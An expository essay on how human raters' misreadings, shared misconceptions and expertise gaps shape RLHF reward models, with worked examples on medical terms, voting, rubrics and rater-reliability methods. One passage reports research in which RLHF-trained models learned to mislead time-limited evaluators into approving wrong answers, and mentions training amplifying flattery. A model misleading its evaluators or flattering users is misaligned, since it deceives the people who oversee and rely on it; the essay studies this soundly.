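In the example of the woman with the cough, suppose "acute bronchitis" (answer A) and "a chest cold" (answer B) are equally good answers. Suppose also that 60% of raters think "acute" means severe and choose B 80% of the time, while the other 40% understand both answers and choose each half the time. B then wins 68% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the best-fitting score difference is log(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75 in B's favour.

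Whether all the raters intend "acute" to mean whatever doctors mean by it or none of them do, the labels are the same, so the reward model is too. It learns how the raters applied their words, regardless of what those words correctly apply to. Its input is the user's prompt and an answer, usually without the question put to the raters, so all it can learn about "safe" or "harmless" is which answers won.

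According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers commonly treat each label as a random draw from a whole population's preferences. On that view, the 0.75 is a correct estimate of what this rater pool prefers. A company that wanted to know what physicians prefer has measured the wrong population, and more labels from the same pool would only make the estimate of that population's preferences more precise.

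The assistant can also end up with a stronger preference than the raters had. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the algebra for a different bias, which they suspect arises when raters are under strain. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and doesn't measure the bias, but the algebra applies equally to a misread word. Engineers usually penalise the assistant for moving far from its starting version. Under ideal training, a score difference of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

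e^(Δr / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant was equally likely to write A or B at the start and λ is 1, it will end up writing B 68% of the time, just as often as the raters chose it. If λ is 0.25, it will write B 95% of the time. Real training is never ideal, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that researchers still have to measure the size of the effect in actual systems.

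In this example the result may be harmless or even helpful, because many readers would misread "acute" as the raters did. It would be less helpful if the reward model penalized the word everywhere, including in a summary for a nurse. It would be worse if the misreading led raters to prefer a false answer to a true one.

### Why more raters may not help

Jury theorems offer a mathematical argument for taking the majority of several raters' labels. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) review these results, which began with the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, in *Jury Theorems*. The classic version assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the two assumptions are in basic tension.

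In an invented example, lay raters independently judge whether answers are correct. On 80% of the answers, each rater has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% involve a shared misconception, so each rater has only a 30% chance of being right.

| Raters per answer | Majority right on ordinary answers | Majority right on misconceived answers | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
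| 3 | 78% | 22% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

Overall accuracy improves as the company adds raters, but it can never exceed 80%. On the misconceived answers, adding raters lowers accuracy, from 30% with a single rater to 8% with a majority vote of eleven.

About 70% of raters will agree on an answer's label whether they are right or share a misconception about it, so the company can't use their agreement to tell which answers are affected. The maximum accuracy is the share of answers that involve no shared misconception, and the company can't work out that share from lay labels alone.

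### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

When most raters are wrong about one answer, the error may still do little damage, because engineers train models on many answers at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied how wrong labels affect the training of five fairly small language models on mathematics problems. The labels came from known correct answers or from a majority vote among the model's own attempts, not from human raters.

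Wilson and colleagues calculated the direction in which a training step would change each model, then compared it with the direction given by correct labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means training pushes the model away from where correct labels would take it. For one model, they corrupted the correct labels, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share with a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct.

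| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Randomly flipping labels made the training step smaller but did not change its direction, even when nearly a third of the labels were wrong. The length rule produced the same number of wrong labels but badly distorted the direction.

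This happens because a problem's own label has very little effect on how the model later answers that problem. At usual batch sizes, it accounts for less than 1% of the change in the answer, and the labels on all the other problems account for the rest. Unrelated errors in those labels cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but errors that follow a common rule all push it the same way.

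The effect of the 20% of misconceived answers in the voting example could therefore depend on whether the errors share a cause. They might reflect thousands of unrelated false beliefs, such as one about the dose of a particular drug and another about the deadline for an appeal. The majority would be wrong about each, but the errors might largely cancel in training. They wouldn't cancel if a single misreading of "acute" caused many of the wrong labels. Wrong labels caused by one misread word may then do more damage than the same number caused by separate factual errors, because the word turns up in so many answers. This is an inference from mathematics problems. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail where people share misconceptions, but they didn't test this.

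Even errors that cancel at each step seem to limit how much a model improves over a longer run. Wilson and colleagues trained their main model for 20 steps and then took its most common answer to each of 500 new problems. The share it got right rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels, but only to 77.2% with majority-vote labels.

Some methods estimate which raters to trust. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trains a model and estimates each rater's reliability at the same time, using only the labels and the raters' identities. On three sets of real crowd labels, this produced more accurate models than majority voting did. But the method treats an unreliable rater's errors as random guesses. If most raters shared a misconception, their labels would agree with one another, and the method would presumably rate them as reliable and give less weight to a physician who contradicted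 them.

### Two rater pools, the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the labels that specialists and crowdworkers gave to the same answers. This single-author preprint uses MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers by six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened specialists judged each pair on a five-point scale. MultiPref isn't confined to medicine or law, so the results can't show how much technical terms contributed to the differences between the two groups.

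Each pool had only two raters, so there was often no majority. The two specialists disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two specialists did too. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie. Jha regards the 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which raters within each pool agreed were probably easier to judge.

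It isn't clear how much of this disagreement comes from expertise. Two pairs of raters from the same pool would also contradict each other sometimes, and Jha doesn't report how often. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with experts they had recruited. The two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, almost as often as the specialists and crowdworkers did, though neither group was an ordinary crowd. Physicians in *ClinAlign* also disagreed with one another a good deal.

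Despite these differences, the six models ranked in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels. Jha warns against relying heavily on this result. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. Jha estimates an 86% chance of a change for ten models spread over the same range.

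Jha also had three LLM judges rate a sample of the pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the specialists, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The effect is rather fragile. In Jha's planned main analysis, the gaps were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. The judges also reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45% of the pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers.

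Still, the tendency is the same as in dietetics and mental health, where Szymanski and colleagues found that lay people agreed with an LLM judge more often than specialists did. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but could not test this.

If LLM judges lean towards lay usage, they could pass it on even if no lay person rates an answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labelled 2,400 responses with a language model to build preference data for legal reward models, then had three other language models relabel them as a check. The four agreed well on correctness (kappa 0.77) and less well on faithfulness (0.38), and only 1.2% of the resulting preferences reversed. The choice of judge evidently mattered little, but four judges that had all learned the same lay reading of a legal term would also agree, so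 only lawyers' labels could reveal the problem.

Jha argues that the choice of rater pool puts at risk any process that uses labels one at a time, including reward-model training, though the tests covered only the judges. The results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that the risk to training depends on whether the two pools differ in a consistent direction, because training also combines many labels. A count of opposite winners can't show whether they do.

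### The argument that deference saves lay feedback

Suppose a lay rater marks the statement "acute bronchitis usually clears up by itself" as incorrect. If she and a physician mean the same disease by "bronchitis," they have answered the same question, and the company can replace her mistaken label with the physician's.

If lay raters and specialists mean the same thing by their labels, a company can put both sets in one dataset and measure how often the lay labels are right. This requires only that the meaning be shared, whether through semantic deference, as many readers of Putnam and Burge suppose, or through the causal connections between speakers that their critics prefer.

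Deference adds something if the rater wants to use a word like "bronchitis" as doctors do. She will probably welcome being corrected, much as Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction. A company that overrules her is then giving her the result she was aiming for. Not every rater will see it this way, since a substantial minority in Braisby's experiments kept to their own view after hearing what scientists thought.

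There is also evidence that correcting labels improves the trained model. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets, then flipped the labels that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. Assistants trained on the data with flipped labels improved more than those trained on the original data.

That procedure only finds labels that go against the general pattern. When most raters share a misconception, their labels set the pattern, and the procedure is most likely to flip the labels of the few people who were right. Finding a shared error requires an outside standard. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes one way to use such a standard. To find labels that rewarded length or flattery, the researchers assembled small sets of comparisons that favoured concise or less flattering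 answers, then estimated how much each label in Anthropic's data pulled the reward model away from those examples. Physicians could presumably supply a similar set for "acute". The shared meaning would justify the company in treating the physicians' examples as correct.

### The argument that it doesn't

A sceptic could agree that lay raters and doctors mean the same disease but deny that this improves the ratings. One rater might reject the statement about bronchitis but would accept a doctor's correction, while another might reject it because he thinks doctors are wrong. The reward model receives the same label from both.

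A rater can mean the right thing by a word without being able to recognise it, as Putnam's elm example shows. Suppose a user describes a tree, one answer identifies it as an elm and another as a beech, and the raters can't tell the two apart. They will split about evenly, so the best-fitting difference between the answers' scores is about log(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. The reward model learns nothing about elms, even if the raters use the word in the botanist's sense. If most of them wrongly believe that smooth bark is the sign of an elm, the model learns that mistake instead.

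Lay raters usually can't refer an answer they're unsure about to a specialist, but they still have to record a rating. The 51 lawyers who rated answers for *JudgmentBench* (2026) could skip tasks outside their area of expertise. Skipping is a form of deference that shows up in the data, and Google told its contractors in 2024 to stop doing it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when unsure raters have to answer, their responses may not reflect any preference.

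Access to an outside source appears to help raters, but mainly on questions with an accepted answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares new annotations with existing human labels. On uncontroversial preferences, people using language-model tools matched the existing labels 87% of the time, compared with 81% for people without them. On potentially controversial preferences, the figures were 77% and 76%. However, the people with tools were consulting a language model, so any word usage they borrowed came from the model and only indirectly from specialists.

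A rater with nobody to ask may defer to the answer she is supposed to judge, because it uses technical vocabulary, sounds confident, and may be the only text on her screen that seems expert. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data. The lay people who accepted most of GPT-3's doubtful medical answers may have been doing something similar.

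Deferring to an answer about what a word means can help a rater. If the answer explains that "acute" refers to how suddenly the illness began, a rater who believes the explanation will read the rest correctly. But a rater who also defers to the answer about the facts can't check it, which defeats the purpose of the rating. When two answers contradict each other, she will probably side with the one that sounds surer, and the reward model will then learn from her label which answer was more convincing.

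Training can make this worse. In an early experiment described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on simulated human ratings. People then had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the models were trained than before, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted wrong answers more often, by up to 24 points for the passages and 18 for the programs. These people could read the passage or run the program, so their main handicap was lack of time. Lay raters of medical answers may also lack the relevant knowledge.

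Later work has asked when training amplifies raters' biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis of flattery, in which a model endorses what the user already believes. Training increases flattery if, among the answers the model already tends to write, those that endorse the user's belief score higher on average. If the same holds for confidence, a modest preference among raters for confident answers would be enough for training to start making the model's answers more confident.

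The sceptic's points are compatible with the case for deference. A shared meaning determines what a lay label should have been, but the label can still be wrong, and nothing in the training procedure moves it towards the specialist's. The shared meaning therefore gives a company a reason to pay physicians to correct lay labels, but doesn't show that the company can do without them.

Even that reason disappears where specialists have no common use of a word, as with the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied.

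### When a lay reading should give way

Whether a lay reading counts as an error also depends on why the company asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they judge as the system's designers would if they had the time. In the evidence role, they help to establish a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they represent the public and are entitled to decide how the system should behave, even where no answer is correct.

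A company should choose and check its raters according to their role. If they stand in for the designers, it makes sense to reject those who disagree with the designers, as OpenAI did with its 75% cut-off for InstructGPT. If they provide evidence about facts, the company should select people who know the subject, and agreement between them is a good sign. If they provide evidence about public opinion or exercise authority, they should be representative of the public. The company then has no reason to expect them to agree, and removing dissenters would distort the result.

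One answer about a cough can raise questions of all these kinds.

| Question about the answer | Raters' role | Whose reading should give way |
|---|---|---|
| Does acute bronchitis usually clear up by itself? | Evidence about a fact | The lay rater's |
| Would the answer alarm ordinary readers? | Evidence about what people think | The physician's |
| Is the tone right for this product? | Extension | Both, to the company's |
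| How small must the risk of pneumonia be for staying at home to count as "safe"? | Authority, unless the company sets the threshold | Neither, once everyone has the facts |

The case for correcting lay labels applies in full to the first question. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. He thinks a simple majority may be defensible for such questions, by the same reasoning as Condorcet's. The voting example shows that relying on a majority is safe only if the raters don't share a misconception about the dose, which is another reason to choose them for their knowledge.

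On the second question, the company needs to know about the misreading of "acute." A rater who takes the word to mean "severe" is right to report that the answer alarms her, and a physician who can't see the problem is a worse judge of how lay readers will react. Coyne would keep the proportions in such cases rather than reduce them to a majority verdict, because a community's opinion is usually divided. If 40% of readers would find an answer alarming, labeling it only "not alarming" leaves out information the company would want.

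How much weight lay readings of a legal word should get can depend on the question. Lay readings of "consent" are evidence when the answer predicts a jury's verdict, but they should give way to the law when a patient asks whether a judge would treat her agreement to surgery as valid.

With the third question, the company may want its raters to apply somebody else's standard. Coyne allows for this, since designers can prefer that the model follow an outside standard of harm. A company that wants "safe" to mean what most emergency physicians mean by it should choose raters who can apply that standard, and it gains little from choosing people who resemble its own staff.

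The fourth question is the hardest because neither medical training nor membership in an ordinary rater pool clearly entitles anyone to decide how much risk other people should accept. According to Coyne, raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to let them decide. Crowdworkers who happened to accept the job meet neither condition.

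Even a group with real authority would need technical terms explained to it. If a representative panel rejected the answer about bronchitis because its members thought "acute" meant severe, they would be judging a more serious illness than the one the answer described. The panel has the right to set the threshold for "safe", but not to decide what "acute" means in medicine or how often bronchitis turns into something worse.

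Coyne's scheme works best when it is already clear what sort of standard a question has. Whether an answer is safe depends on several things, including the facts, how the reader will probably act and how much risk is tolerable. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters and instructions. He concedes that somebody must still decide how much weight to give each dimension. A single overall preference also involves that decision, but each rater makes it privately when she chooses an answer, and the reward model learns the average of those choices.

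Coyne also worries about companies that describe their raters as having one role and treat them as having another. A company can say it trusted experts or the public even though it controlled the instructions and discarded the labels it disliked. The raters then seem responsible for a harmful answer, although the company made the important decisions. A company could also make the opposite mistake with lay ratings of medical answers. It could ask people which answer they prefer, then present this evidence about the public as evidence that the answers are medically sound.

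## Ways to bring specialists' meanings into lay ratings

A company that wants physicians' judgement on medical questions doesn't have to hire a physician for every label. It can explain physicians' words to lay raters, or ask lay raters questions that need less medical knowledge. It can also have physicians write the criteria, judge only some of the answers, or label a sample that shows how far to trust the other raters' labels.

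### Explaining the words and testing the raters

The simplest remedy is to define terms in a note beside the rating form. The note could tell raters that "acute" means sudden, and that an answer is unsafe if someone who follows it might put off urgent care. The rater who took "acute" to mean severe would then read the answer about bronchitis correctly, but the rater whose uncle went into hospital with bronchitis would still be missing a fact about the illness. Both raters would also have to interpret a new word, "urgent".

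Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies*, built a tool that showed crowdworkers a definition when they moved the cursor over a term such as "third parties" or "explicit consent". (This is a different group from the Wilson and colleagues who flipped labels on mathematics problems.) The definitions covered the questions and answer options but not the policies, so workers still had to interpret the companies' own vocabulary. Every worker had the definitions, so we can't tell how much they helped. Pilot tests showed that people needed more instructions than the researchers had first written.

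More thorough training doesn't always work. Kumar's crowdworkers still differed from communication experts after an hour of training, and Jafari's psychiatrists still disagreed widely after practicing together for 90 minutes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that, for general preference data, trained annotators with a structured protocol often couldn't decide confidently which answer was better.

Worked cases can show raters where specialists draw a boundary, which definitions can't. They have to be cases that the lay and specialist meanings would classify differently. For "acute", a mild cold is a better example than a heart attack, because doctors call both acute but lay raters may take the word to mean "severe".

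A company can also make raters pass an exam based on specialists' labels. For *HPSv3* (2025), a project on judging computer-generated images, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs of images. Candidates then judged 20 of those pairs and had to match the artists' choice on at least 16. A candidate who guessed would pass less than 1% of the time, one who agreed with the artists on 70% of all pairs would pass about 24% of the time, and one who agreed on 80% would pass about 63% of the time.

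Such an exam screens out careless raters better than it screens out raters with a particular misconception. Suppose three of the 20 questions in a medical exam depend on the medical sense of "acute". A rater who gets only those three wrong scores 17 and passes. If most candidates share her misreading, the company will hire otherwise careful raters who make the same mistake. It could require a perfect score on those three questions, but only if it already knew that candidates misread "acute".

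### Asking smaller questions

Wilson and colleagues asked crowdworkers nine narrow questions about a privacy policy instead of asking whether it was good. The questions were whether the company collects contact, financial, location and health information, whether it shares each of these, and whether users can have their data deleted. Workers could answer that the policy was unclear or didn't address the matter. For most answers they also had to mark the passage they relied on.

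Ten crowdworkers read each of 26 policies from news and shopping websites, as did five graduate students in law and public policy who had experience with such documents. Everyone read whole policies, because a company may state in one section that it doesn't share data and list exceptions in another.

The researchers used the students' answer as the standard when at least four of the five agreed on it, which left 194 of the 234 combinations of policy and question. The table uses the revised figures from *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2018).

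| Crowdworkers who had to agree | Combinations with an answer | Answers that matched the students' |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 182 | 168 (92%) |
| 7 of 10 | 161 | 150 (93%) |
| 8 of 10 | 140 | 135 (96%) |
| 9 of 10 | 103 | 101 (98%) |
| 10 of 10 | 48 | 47 (98%) |

When eight workers agreed, they contradicted the students in only five of 140 cases. Most of the crowd therefore rarely shared a misreading here, unlike in the voting example, where shared misreadings affected a fifth of the answers. But requiring eight workers to agree left 54 of the 194 combinations without an answer, presumably the harder ones. The workers were also judged against the students' reading, and Reidenberg's group had found that such students don't always read policies as privacy experts do.

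Asking only what the policy stated probably helped, because nobody had to know that a company may often do things its policy doesn't mention. More than half of the students' agreed answers (102 of 194) were that the policy was unclear or didn't address the question. The researchers counted those two answers as one because the crowdworkers struggled to tell them apart.

Even with narrow questions, crowdworkers sometimes agreed far less often than the students. On whether companies share location data, the students reached agreement for 20 of the 26 policies, and in 19 of those they agreed that the policy was unclear or silent. The crowdworkers reached agreement for only six. Perhaps they had trouble finding the relevant passages, which companies tend to scatter. To help with this, the researchers trained software on the passages the students had marked and had it highlight the five or ten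 most relevant paragraphs for new workers. The highlighting evidently didn't make workers read the passages more alike. On 90 combinations from 12 policies, they reached agreement on 64 without highlighting and on 63 and 66 with it, and accuracy stayed at 97 to 98%.

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) divided the text instead of the question. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 wrote the rest. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The table gives Randolph's kappa, a measure of agreement that assumes chance would spread labels evenly over the categories. The sentence-level figures vary because the researchers combined the ratings in two ways.

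| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A physician can usually check a fact within one sentence, but a sentence may seem irrelevant until she has read the rest of the answer. To judge whether an answer communicates the risks, she has to think of warnings it left out, and physicians didn't agree on that with either method. The kappa values for correctness were high partly because there were few errors. Most labels were therefore the same, and Randolph's kappa, unlike Cohen's, doesn't adjust for this.

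Rating by sentence also seems to have changed what physicians meant by "correct". They gave the doctors' answers an average correctness score of 0.78 out of 1 when they rated whole answers, but 0.99 when they rated sentences. GPT-4's average rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians rating whole answers confused correctness with completeness. If physicians confuse the two, lay raters probably do too.

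The method is slower, at about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, though rating three sentences gave results close to those from rating six. It can miss errors that only appear when a reader compares two sentences, such as mismatched doses. It also doesn't give lay raters medical knowledge, so a rater who can't tell whether an answer about bronchitis is correct will find its key sentence just as hard to judge. But the company can send that sentence to a physician and leave the rest to the lay rater.

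### Criteria written by specialists

With a rubric, specialists decide in advance what an answer should contain, and a separate grader checks whether it does. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known medical example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones an answer meets.

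To test the model, OpenAI had physicians judge whether 34 widely used criteria were met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, about as high as the agreement among the physicians themselves. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707.

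The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians confirm with the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "not met". It is useful here because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of their judgements but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

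Those 34 criteria aren't typical of the benchmark. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, and physicians had written 35,028 of them each for a single conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, offers some evidence about criteria of this kind. Two physicians per case judged recent models' answers on about 13 criteria each. They agreed on 75.6% of the items worded identically for both (kappa 0.51), similar to the agreement among physicians in OpenAI's test.

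A good criterion replaces a hard word with something a lay rater can look for. "The answer is safe" might become "the answer tells the reader to get help if she becomes short of breath", which a lay rater can check without knowing anything about pneumonia. But many criteria use words as open to interpretation as "safe". If the criterion is that an answer "recommends prompt medical care", one rater may count "see someone in the next few days" and another may not. If the answer must recommend a chest X-ray, a lay rater may not know whether "imaging" is enough.

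Language models have the same difficulty. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models apply the same HealthBench criteria to pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with deliberately inserted errors. A model's scores could favour the original, favour the altered version or tie. Exactly two models agreed on 53.6% of pairs and all three differed on 8.8%, which leaves about 38% on which they were unanimous. This is a strict test of agreement, because changing the verdict on one criterion is usually enough to break a tie.

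Little of the physicians' disagreement can be traced to a few badly worded criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion being applied explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Evaluative wording was associated with more disagreement but explained about 1% of the variation. Their best attempt to predict disputed cases from features such as length and wording was barely better than guessing.

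These percentages may understate the effect of the criteria's wording. Nearly all cases had only two raters, so whether they disagreed was partly chance, and even an important cause would explain only a small share of the variation in disagreement. For example, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the user's message left out relevant information, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain, yet this large difference explained only about 3% of the variation. The analysis also can't separate how a physician reads a criterion from how she reads the answer. The word "prompt", for example, is clear when an answer says "call an ambulance now", but its meaning is in doubt when an answer is borderline.

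The points attached to the criteria also reflect a view of what matters. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, argues that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted its criteria without a clear rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. An answer can also make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several minor ones. A lay rater who fills in such a rubric perfectly applies the physicians' standards, including any that other physicians would reject.

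The later HealthBench Professional is further from lay questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which clinicians put professional queries to a model, with physician-written rubrics and an adjustment for answer length. In both versions a model applies the physicians' rubrics, so the results don't show how well lay people would apply them.

### Sending some answers to specialists

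A company can save physicians' time by sending them only the answers that lay raters are likely to get wrong. Most research on this kind of routing has divided work between people and AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*, in which people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest.

Ding and colleagues developed a rule for choosing the comparisons. One model estimates the probability, p, that a given user would prefer the first of two answers. Three other models make the same estimate, and μ is their average. The rule then estimates how wrong the first model is likely to be:

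expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the first model predicts 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57, so the comparison is a good one to give to a person. If they all predict 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. The rule can also give extra weight to users whose preferences the model predicts badly. With this weighting and real labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained models closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The users were simulated, and real people may be less predictable.

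The same rule could choose which lay labels a physician should check, with p as the lay raters' estimate and μ as the estimate from several models. It would catch answers on which lay raters and models disagree. But if the models have picked up the lay reading of a term, as Jha's results suggest they might, both will agree on 0.9 and the rule won't send the answer to a physician. Checking only the labels on which lay raters disagree with each other has the same weakness. In the privacy study, this would have sent a specialist 54 combinations but not the five on which the crowd confidently contradicted the students.

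Routing answers to specialists by subject doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A company can send everything medical to physicians, but that is expensive. It would be cheaper to send specialists only the answers that use words with both an everyday and a technical sense, such as "acute", "positive" and "consideration". The vocabulary studies provide a start on a list of these words, though relying on the list would miss misconceptions that have nothing to do with vocabulary.

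Physicians can also help by checking a random sample of the answers on which lay raters agree, which shows the company roughly how often a shared misconception leads to wrong ratings. If lay majorities are wrong on a fifth of these answers, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 12 and 28 mistakes. The company won't yet know which of the other answers are misrated, but physicians who read the mistakes may see what they have in common.

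### Estimating whom to trust

Statisticians have tried to improve crowd labels without consulting specialists at all. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each rater's error rates from the labels alone. It assumes that every answer has a true label, and that each rater has a fixed chance of giving each label when a particular one is true. A rater might, for instance, catch 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 30% of safe ones. The method works as follows:

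1. Take the majority label for each answer as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional truth to estimate that rater's error rates, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is safe or unsafe.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the third step, one good rater can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe. Ana catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, while Ben and Carl each catch 60% and wrongly flag 30%. Ana marks an answer unsafe and the other two mark it safe. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288 for unsafe and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196 for safe. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives about a 60% chance that the answer is unsafe.

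REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues that also trains a language model, gives each rater a reliability β between 0 and 1, and assumes that the chance of a label, out of K possible ones, is

P(label) = β × (the model's predicted probability of that label) + (1 − β) / K

A rater with a reliability (β) of 1 follows the model's prediction, and one with a β of 0 guesses. Training adjusts both the model and the reliabilities to fit the labels as closely as possible. Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per answer, but REALM can work with one because it compares raters using what the model has learned from other answers.

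Ghiasvand and colleagues compared the methods by training small language models on the labels. Two rows in the table use real crowd labels from pools built to combine the best and worst annotators. The other two use labels from three simulated raters, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks (real labels) | 85% | 92% | 94% |
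| Toxic comments (real labels) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Biomedical questions, three options (simulated) | 29% | 19% | 61% |
| Everyday physics, two options (simulated) | 39% | 35% | 65% |

Dawid and Skene's method did well on the real labels but did worse than a majority vote when poor raters outnumbered the good one. It starts from the majority's labels, so it classified the good rater as the unreliable one.

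REALM's success on the physics questions is surprising. With only two options, the two poor raters gave the same wrong answer about 81% of the time, as if they shared a misconception, so the labels alone would make them look like the reliable pair. The language model probably favoured the right answers before training, so the good rater's labels fitted it better. The model's prior knowledge would then have served as the outside standard. A current model may well have learned what doctors mean by "acute" and could help in the same way, but it can't be relied on for a term whose lay sense it has learned, or for a disputed threshold of "safe".

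No method that uses only the raters' labels can identify a shared misconception. Suppose ten lay raters call an answer unsafe and a physician calls it safe, and the same split recurs whenever an answer contains "acute". The labels would be the same whether the ten or the physician were right, so the method would give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one. The company has to specify which labels to trust, for example by treating the physician's labels on a few hundred answers as correct.

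Even then, the method can go wrong by assuming that raters err independently. Imagine that physicians' labels show that 10% of answers containing "acute" are unsafe, and that a lay rater flags 90% of the unsafe ones and half of the safe ones. If one lay rater flags an answer, the chance that it is unsafe is 17%. If ten such raters flag it independently, the chance is over 97%. But if all ten misread the word in the same answers, the chance is still 17%, because the other nine labels add no information. For words like this, it would be safer to treat the lay majority as a single rater.

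A rater's reliability also varies with the subject, but basic REALM gives each rater a single reliability value. A rater who judges most answers very well but always misreads "acute" would get a high value. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest letting the value depend on the question, but leave this for future work. They also found the estimates least accurate when raters had only two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

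### Which questions to ask whom

A company can ask a lay rater only about what she can know, instead of estimating how much to trust her in general. For the answer about the cough, the company might divide the questions like this.

| Question | Who should answer it | How to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the answer clear? | Lay readers | Ask them to say in their own words what it tells them to do |
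| Did it address my worry? | The person who asked | Ask about the whole answer |
| Does it say when to get help? | Several lay raters, with a specialist for disputed cases | Offer "yes", "no" and "unclear", and have them mark the passage |
| Is it true that acute bronchitis usually clears up by itself? | A physician | Ask about the single sentence |
| Does it leave out an important warning? | A physician | Provide a checklist of possible warnings |
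| Is the remaining risk small enough? | Whoever is entitled to set the threshold | State the risk, as estimated by physicians |

Lay people are the best judges of whether an answer dealt with their own worry. The woman with the cough may have wanted to know whether she could visit her newborn nephew, and a physician who rates the answer as relevant to "cough and slight fever" could easily miss that. A crowdworker could miss it too, because most lay raters didn't write the question they are judging and can only guess what its author was worried about. When the person who asked is available, her rating is worth more than theirs.

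Lay readers are also the authority on whether an answer seemed clear to them, but they may be wrong about whether they understood it, as with the "progressing" tumour. If they restate the answer, a physician can compare their version with the original.

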